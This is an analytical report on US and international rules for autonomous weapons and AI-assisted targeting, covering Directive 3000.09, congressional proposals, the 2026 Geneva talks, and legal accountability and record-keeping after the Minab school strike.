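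| Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles on operations | A gun that protects an unmanned boat from drones |
| Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | A jammer that disables a drone's radio |

Autonomous weapons can be exempt from the senior review only if they target equipment. A supervised gun that defends a base against drones can skip the review, but one that selects people approaching the fence as targets cannot.

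Research is exempt too. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, as saying that the policy does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. A military laboratory could therefore stage a strike like the one in Scout AI's film without the three officials' approval. The weapon would still need their approval before a unit used it in operations, even if it were a prototype, because the definition of fielding covers prototypes.

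The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only that review and its checklist, so on a plain reading the department would still have to test the weapon, and the standard of human judgment would still apply. But there would be no guarantee that anyone outside the development programme had checked the test results.

It is hard to tell how well these rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the three officials have ever rejected a weapon.

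### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum whose assurance clause limits suppliers' power over military AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, reported in late September that the Pentagon had not released a new version. None appears to have become public by early December.

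The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. Congress might know which, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

One aim of the revision is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a passage of the memorandum quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego fears that this could mean less testing and less human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work. That offers some reassurance about weapons that miss or break down, but less about a weapon that reliably hits the target its software selects when that target is a school.

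The Pentagon is also setting up a headquarters to build and buy drones faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command is to reach its first operating stage by 1 October 2027. A full combatant command needs authority from Congress, though according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come. The directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and legally reviewing weapons. If the new command is to develop weapons itself, the revised directive should give it the same duties.

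### The targeting doctrine

American targeting doctrine covers how staff decide what to attack, a stage the directive mostly leaves out. The April 2026 version is unclassified but not public, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account of it, which NDTV carried. A new chapter in the doctrine on the future of targeting refers to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

"Initiates actions" could cover both an AI system that tells a drone to take another look at a road and one that orders a strike. The first action is routine, but monitoring a strike order would be useful only if the monitor had time to understand the order and stop it. Bloomberg's account does not include a definition that would settle which actions the doctrine means.

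The same document acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tools the staff use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war. The update also adds material on reducing harm to civilians.

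The Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" did not define a critical decision. Patriot and Phalanx can fire in automatic mode without a person approving each shot, so the statement can be true of them only if the critical decision is to switch that mode on. By that standard, a person who launches a drone that searches for its own target would also count as a human in the loop.

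### What Congress requires now

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons rather than limiting them. It gets yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but can include a classified annex.

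The department notifies Congress of a waiver only after granting it, so Congress can object but can't prevent it. A unit could use the weapon for a month before any member of Congress heard about the waiver. The department also doesn't have to notify Congress when it decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review or that targeting software is not a weapon. Those decisions may matter more than waivers, because they can keep a system out of the review permanently.

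A broader provision of the same 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, so Maven should qualify. A targeting tool used by 40 specialists might not, even if its mistakes were more dangerous. Basumallik and colleagues also see a conflict between these deadlines and how quickly companies release new models. A model that the Pentagon adopted in early 2026 could be in use for almost two years, and obsolete, before the first assessment was due.

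### The proposals for 2027

The House and Senate armed services committees both wanted to go further in the defence bill for 2027. They approved their drafts in June 2026, and negotiations were still under way in July.

The House draft matters for language models because it directly covers software that recommends targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the draft as covering systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force, including planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a big change. He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another, while a model's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

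The draft's wording could cover the program that summarised the reports about the brickworks, because leaving out the displaced families would influence the decision even though the program recommended nothing. The wording would be less likely to cover a GenAI.mil agent that answers questions about the law of armed conflict, if the agent's builders never intended it for strikes. The House draft would leave the Pentagon to decide what the new guidelines require.

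The Senate draft is more specific. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also write the existing senior review into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

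Recording a language model's "logic" would be difficult, because the reasons a model writes out for its choice may not be what produced it. A record of the exact prompt, the model version and the documents it received would be more useful, because investigators could rerun the request many times and change one document to see whether the answer changed.

NOTUS adds that the Senate draft would forbid planning attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment but does not specify what that judgment would involve. The draft would therefore turn a flexible policy into a flexible law, which would still be a gain because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but cannot repeal a statute. Liang notes that the draft relies for enforcement on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

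### What happened in Geneva

The 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, around 100 countries support binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so any one party could block the proposal.

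*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the proposed task through the week as its supporters tried to persuade the objectors.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
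| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night it reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The American role is harder to judge. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible for weakening the text. But Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the *Guardian* the American delegates sought consensus while the Russians obstructed in bad faith. The United States still did not want a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, another summary of the *Guardian*'s report, mentions an American proposal to take five years to agree on a mandate.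 The United States argues against a ban on the grounds that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, an argument the Congressional Research Service traces to a 2018 paper.

Antena 3 lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. That position may commit China to less than it seems, because in a 2022 paper for the same talks China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined partly as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. A drone with a working off switch might fall outside such a ban.

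The positions of some European states are also unclear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO countries were open to a protocol, but that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. The three countries may have been willing to discuss a protocol as long as it did not bind them to much.

The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president as saying that the talks would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, considered a binding treaty still possible. It is, but any party can block it, because the experts' instrument will also need consensus.

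The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. It also pointed to an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 states backed binding rules in Geneva. The General Assembly figure is higher partly because more states are members, and perhaps also because "an instrument" need not be binding.

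Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did in 2008 when they banned cluster munitions. The treaty would not need Russian or American consent, and it would bind only the countries that joined. If Russia and the United States stayed out, it could still affect the companies and allies that supply them.

In September, before the conference, the United States and Russia forced the experts to remove a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, IANS reports. Of the provisions lost, this was the most relevant to language models because, depending on its final wording, it might have applied to a model in a data centre as well as one on a drone.

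### A cloud model that ranks targets

Suppose a language model in a classified cloud ranks eleven vehicles, an officer approves the second on the list, and a pilot bombs it. Under Directive 3000.09, the model is probably not a weapon system or part of one, so it needs neither the directive's tests nor a senior review. The weapon the pilot uses is at most semi-autonomous. The experts' September description of autonomous weapons does not seem to cover the attack, because people approved it and carried it out.

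The law of war applies in full. The officer can use the ranking as a reason to look at a vehicle, but must still do what is feasible to verify that it is a lawful target and that the attack would be proportionate. If the House proposal became law, the Pentagon would also need guidelines for the ranking software. At present, an officer who used the software for an hour without opening any original reports might break the law of war or a unit's own orders, but not the directive.

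Suppose a programmer connects the list to an armed drone, which attacks whichever vehicle comes first. The model runs in the same place and gives the same answers as before, but the model and the drone together now select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator. The combination needs both senior approvals, realistic tests and a legal review. Before anyone launches the drone, a person has to make all the legal judgements that the officer used to make about each vehicle.

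### An onboard model that picks after launch

The drone in the earlier example, which had 30 minutes to find a rocket launcher in a 4-by-3-kilometre district, is easier to classify. It is autonomous if its onboard model is allowed to attack any launcher there after the link fails, because a type of target is not a specific target group. No exemption applies, because the drone is attacking, not defending anything. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review, and the notice could reach Congress a month after the flight.

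The commander has to make the legal judgements without knowing where the launcher will be. An attack that would be proportionate in an empty field could be unlawful beside a clinic. The commander can either make sure an attack would be lawful anywhere in the district or exclude the places where it would not be. The drone must be able to follow those limits.

If an operator marks one launcher on the video before the link fails, the same drone with the same onboard model counts as semi-autonomous. It may then finish the attack alone without having gone through a senior review, provided it has no mode designed to select targets without an operator.

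| Where the model runs | Who selects the target | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | An officer, from the model's list | Model outside the directive; weapon at most semi-autonomous | No |
| Data centre | The model, which sends its choice to a drone | Autonomous | Yes |
| On the drone | An operator, who marks one launcher | Semi-autonomous | No |
| On the drone | The model, from a description | Autonomous | Yes |

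Where the model runs matters more once an attack is under way. An operator can stop a drone that depends on a data centre by cutting the connection, at least until the drone starts its final approach. A drone that carries its own model and has no link can't be supervised, so the exemptions for supervised weapons would not cover it even if it were defending a base. It might also fail the Senate's proposed requirement that people be able to intervene. The ICRC has called for the same requirement since 2021.

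Staff who learn that families are sheltering beside a launcher under attack must cancel the attack if they can, but they can't call back a jammed drone. The law doesn't require them to cancel it then, but it does cover the earlier choice of weapon. A commander who expects jamming must therefore consider, before launch, whether a drone that staff could call back would do the job with less risk to civilians.

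## Who answers for a strike that a language model helped to plan?

Nine months after American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, the Pentagon has not published its findings on why it happened. Responsibility might fall on the commander who approved the strike, the staff who prepared it, the state they served, the company that built the targeting software, or the supplier of a language model inside that software. An accuser would have to prove something different against each of them, and a language model can make most of those things harder to prove.

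### What happened at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, once part of a military base, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporter speaks in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), found at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

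President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. But Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

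The full investigation has moved slowly. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, Central Command, which ran the war, received findings in April but wanted to investigate further because the failures went back years. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials had described it as nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that the work was continuing. In late November there was still no official explanation of the causes, according to a Russian summary of The Atlantic's reporting. The House draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completing it, but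 the Pentagon would decide when it was complete.

The available information about the causes therefore comes from leaks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes satellite images that showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. An analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as military. Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finish the target list.

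### Did an AI system contribute?

Investigators reportedly concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven targeting system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That was a human mistake about what the software does. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. The two accounts are compatible, because staff could have trusted an old record and also expected Maven to flag it if it was out of date.

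In another leak, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the staff can hardly have been waiting for software to warn them. Perhaps the warnings appeared on so many records that people stopped reading them, but still assumed that a serious contradiction would trigger a more prominent one. A log of which warnings appeared, and who dismissed them, would show whether this happened. It would also affect how much blame the staff deserve, because ignoring a warning is worse than never receiving one.

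It is not known whether a language model played any part. Claude ran inside Maven at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. It also reported that investigators were examining whether any AI model was to blame. House Democrats asked Hegseth that month whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

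A language model that searched only the main targeting database could not have found the analyst's note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the investigators' two central findings were the missed note and the unconnected systems. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. It also warns that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale. Both points fit Minab, which involved an old error and a fast campaign.

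### The commander and the staff

To convict the approving commander of a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove more than carelessness. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, although the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that recklessness could be enough. A commander who honestly believed the file was correct did not intend to hit a school. To show recklessness, the prosecutor would need evidence that the commander knew of a serious risk that the file was wrong and went ahead anyway.

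Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must show that subordinates committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine is hard to apply to a software error, because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, and an analyst who believed a bad summary has probably not committed one either.

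In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and disciplined 16 of them, but brought no criminal charges. It reasoned that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Dereliction of duty, an offence in American military law that covers neglect, would be easier to prove than a war crime after a strike like the one in Minab.

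A language model gives the commander a better excuse, because courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time. In the imaginary strike on the brickworks, the commander could point to a clear summary that mentioned no families and that a planner and a lawyer had also accepted. The prosecutor would have to produce the missing report and show that a reasonable commander would have looked for it.

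Test results could weaken that excuse. Suppose tests had shown that the tool left an important report out of 2 in every 100 summaries. A commander might fairly rely on the summary for any single target. But a headquarters that handled 1,000 targets a day should expect 20 such omissions, and whoever adopted the tool without adding a check could not call them unforeseeable. The person most at fault might therefore be a senior official who approved the tool months earlier and never heard of the brickworks.

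Operators are easier to identify but often less responsible. The crew that launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually can't tell what is there, and a court could generally punish them for obeying only if the order was plainly unlawful. An analyst who asked the model for the summary had more chance to notice the omission, but perhaps only minutes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. Automation bias makes that outcome more likely, because it leads analysts to trust the model's output without checking it, and an investigator who knows the result can easily see what they should have checked.

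### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. If a weapon makes its own choices, he argues, its programmers can't fairly be blamed for choices they could not predict, especially if they disclosed the risk, and the commander can't fairly be blamed for choices he or she did not control. He also argues that punishing the machine would be meaningless, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

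The usual answer is that a commander can be blamed for choosing to use an unpredictable tool. An officer who fires inaccurate artillery into a town, for example, can't escape blame by pointing out that nobody could predict where each shell would land. This seems right if the commander knew, or could have found out, how often the tool fails. It is less convincing if the supplier never disclosed the failure rate or nobody measured it.

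Responsibility for a strike can be divided among so many people that none of them bears enough of it to be punished. This can happen even with decision support, which seems to avoid Sparrow's problem because a person approves every strike. According to the leaked accounts of Minab, one analyst noticed and recorded the changes, other people ran databases that did not connect, planners worked to a deadline, and some staff trusted Maven. Several of them may have behaved reasonably given what they could see. This problem of many hands is older than AI, and it would exist even if Claude had not been involved.

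The gap in responsibility mostly covers conduct that is worse than an honest mistake but falls short of a crime. Language models did not create this gap, but they can widen it by making mistakes look more reasonable. Punishing serious negligence more readily could narrow it, as could making the state pay instead of relying on individual guilt.

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever soldier or program made the error. Iran would need to show that the United States broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, but would not need to prove that Claude, Maven or a particular analyst failed. An honest mistake after proper checks might not break a rule, and the United States holds most of the evidence about those checks.

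Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. The finding is not binding, but it could help a later case.

A court that can hear the claim may be hard to find. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented in some form. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States there, partly under a 1955 treaty between the two countries. The case ended in 1996 when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2018. Families would do no better suing the US government in an American court,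 because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits some negligence suits against it, excludes claims over wartime combat and injuries abroad.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally guilty. The same rule would work for strikes planned with language models, since victims would not have to work out which component failed. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the deaths, but the compensation could pay for a child's medical care. As of October the United States had announced no compensation for the families in Minab.

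### The companies

A family suing Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its product was defective or its work careless, and that this caused the strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A source added that after the strike Palantir built tools to recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people might have missed, which suggests such a check was technically possible. But American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

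The maker of the language model is one step further from the strike. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, an expert trying to prove the model was at fault would want to run the original prompt many times. If 90 out of 100 summaries left out the families, the omission would look like a defect. If only two did, the maker could reply that it had warned customers to check the output. And if the integrator's search never retrieved the report, the maker has a complete defence.

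American law also protects military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter sued its maker over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. These conditions are harder to apply to a language model than to a helicopter hatch.

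| Condition in *Boyle* | How it might apply to a language model |
|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | Doubtful for a commercial model whose weights no official designed; easier for instructions or search rules that the Pentagon approved |
| The product matched them | Hard to show if the specification is a test score |
| The supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not | Published test results help the supplier; keeping quiet about a known fault could cost it the defence |

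Contractors have stronger protection when the claim arises from combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit that relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner had brought against the government and the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis combat system. The court reasoned that forces in combat and their suppliers owe no duty of reasonable care to the people those forces attack. Families from Minab would face almost the same facts, except that the strike hit a school and the system was Maven. In 2009 the appeals court in Washington extended similar protection to contractors working under military command. The protection may be weaker where a contractor ignored the military's instructions, a question that *Hencely v. Fluor* brought before the Supreme Court in 2025.

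This leaves the Pentagon as the customer best placed to hold a supplier to account through its contract. The secrecy around its classified AI deals, which the Office of Senator Warren criticised, prevents outsiders from knowing whether the Pentagon kept that power or who bears the cost if a model fails.

### Who is checking?

Courts depend on somebody having measured how well a tool works. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, examined who measures this at the Pentagon. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. Its central AI office writes the guidance on responsible use, and the military services and agencies carry it out. Until August 2025 the head of that office reported to the deputy secretary. The office now reports to the research under-secretary, whose job includes getting new technology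 into service.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says the auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as a careful team should. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it was fielded. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects can't represent 378. But monitoring is easiest to build in early, and without it nobody will know a tool's error rate in use. A prosecutor would then find it hard to prove that a commander should have known about the errors.

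The division meant to help these teams had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. It also reports that the council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. At a hearing that May, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said the department had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

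The principles come from a memo, so a team can ignore them without breaking a binding instruction. According to GAO, the January 2026 AI strategy also presents its demand for models without usage-policy limits as a clarification of what "responsible AI" means. Most people would expect responsible AI to include some limits on use.

In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of two reported AI failures. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access. One incident was Minab. In the other, the military called off an operation to intercept a ship after false information, possibly invented by an AI system, appeared in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. According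 to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, the false information was that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

The ship case is more likely to be a language-model error, because these models are known to invent plausible statements. But the public material does not identify the system, and the senators' statement does not independently establish that either failure happened. The senators also wanted standards to ensure that no intelligence product contains an AI-generated error. No inspector could guarantee that, but intelligence agencies could mark every passage that a model wrote, so that the next reader knows which ones to check.

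### The records an investigator needs

Even with unrestricted access, an inspector general would depend on what the software had saved. The table lists the records that would matter most and who would probably hold them, though this can vary with the contract and the software's design.

| Record | What it could settle | Supplier's cloud | Air-gapped data centre | On a field device or weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
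| Exact model version | Whether a known fault was present | Supplier or cloud partner | Centre's operator and military | Unit that loaded it |
| Instructions and settings | Whether somebody told the model to ignore old reports | Integrator and military; perhaps supplier | Integrator and military | Device, and whoever prepared it |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model ever received the warning | Integrator's software and military | Integrator's software and military | Device; unit may have a copy of the files |
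| Output | What the model told the staff | Supplier or cloud partner, and military | Operator and military | Device, unless it sent a copy |
| Reviewer's changes | Whether a person corrected or ignored anything | Integrator's software | Integrator's software | Device or control station; none after contact is lost |
| Times | How long the review took, and whether a warning came first | All of them, if their clocks agree | Operator, integrator and military | Device and control station |
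| Final order | Who approved what | Military | Military | Military has the launch order; only the device may record the target it chose |

Storage costs too little to justify not keeping these records. At roughly four bytes of text per token, Maven's wartime 20 billion tokens a day come to 80 gigabytes, or about 29 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard disks. Images and video need far more space, but the log can link to the original files, as long as nobody deletes them.

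One advantage of a supplier's cloud is that somebody outside the chain of command may hold a copy of the records. But a company can be reluctant to give evidence, and it may delete old logs on schedule or retire the model version that an investigator needs to run again. An air-gapped centre can keep everything, but the supplier can't confirm that the records are complete, because it never saw them. If Claude did summarise anything about Minab, rerunning the request would require the version that the Pentagon had in February. The department has since moved to exclude Claude from its systems, so somebody would need to have saved that version.

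Secrecy can keep even complete records out of court. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government refused, citing national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. An inspector with a security clearance can read records withheld from a court, but the inspector's findings may stay secret too.

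A weapon that explodes destroys its own log, but the unit can save a copy of the model, its instructions, the loaded files and the commander's limits before launch. While the link lasts, the weapon can also send back short records of what it has detected and why it chose a target. Investigators may have only the wreckage and the launch order as evidence of what happened after the link failed. They could run the saved software on simulated images of the district, but they would have to guess what the camera saw.

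The military could make tampering with surviving records easier to detect without revealing secrets. Software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each day's log and send it to an inspector general. If anyone later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. This would protect the record of a dismissed warning, but only if the software had recorded the warning.
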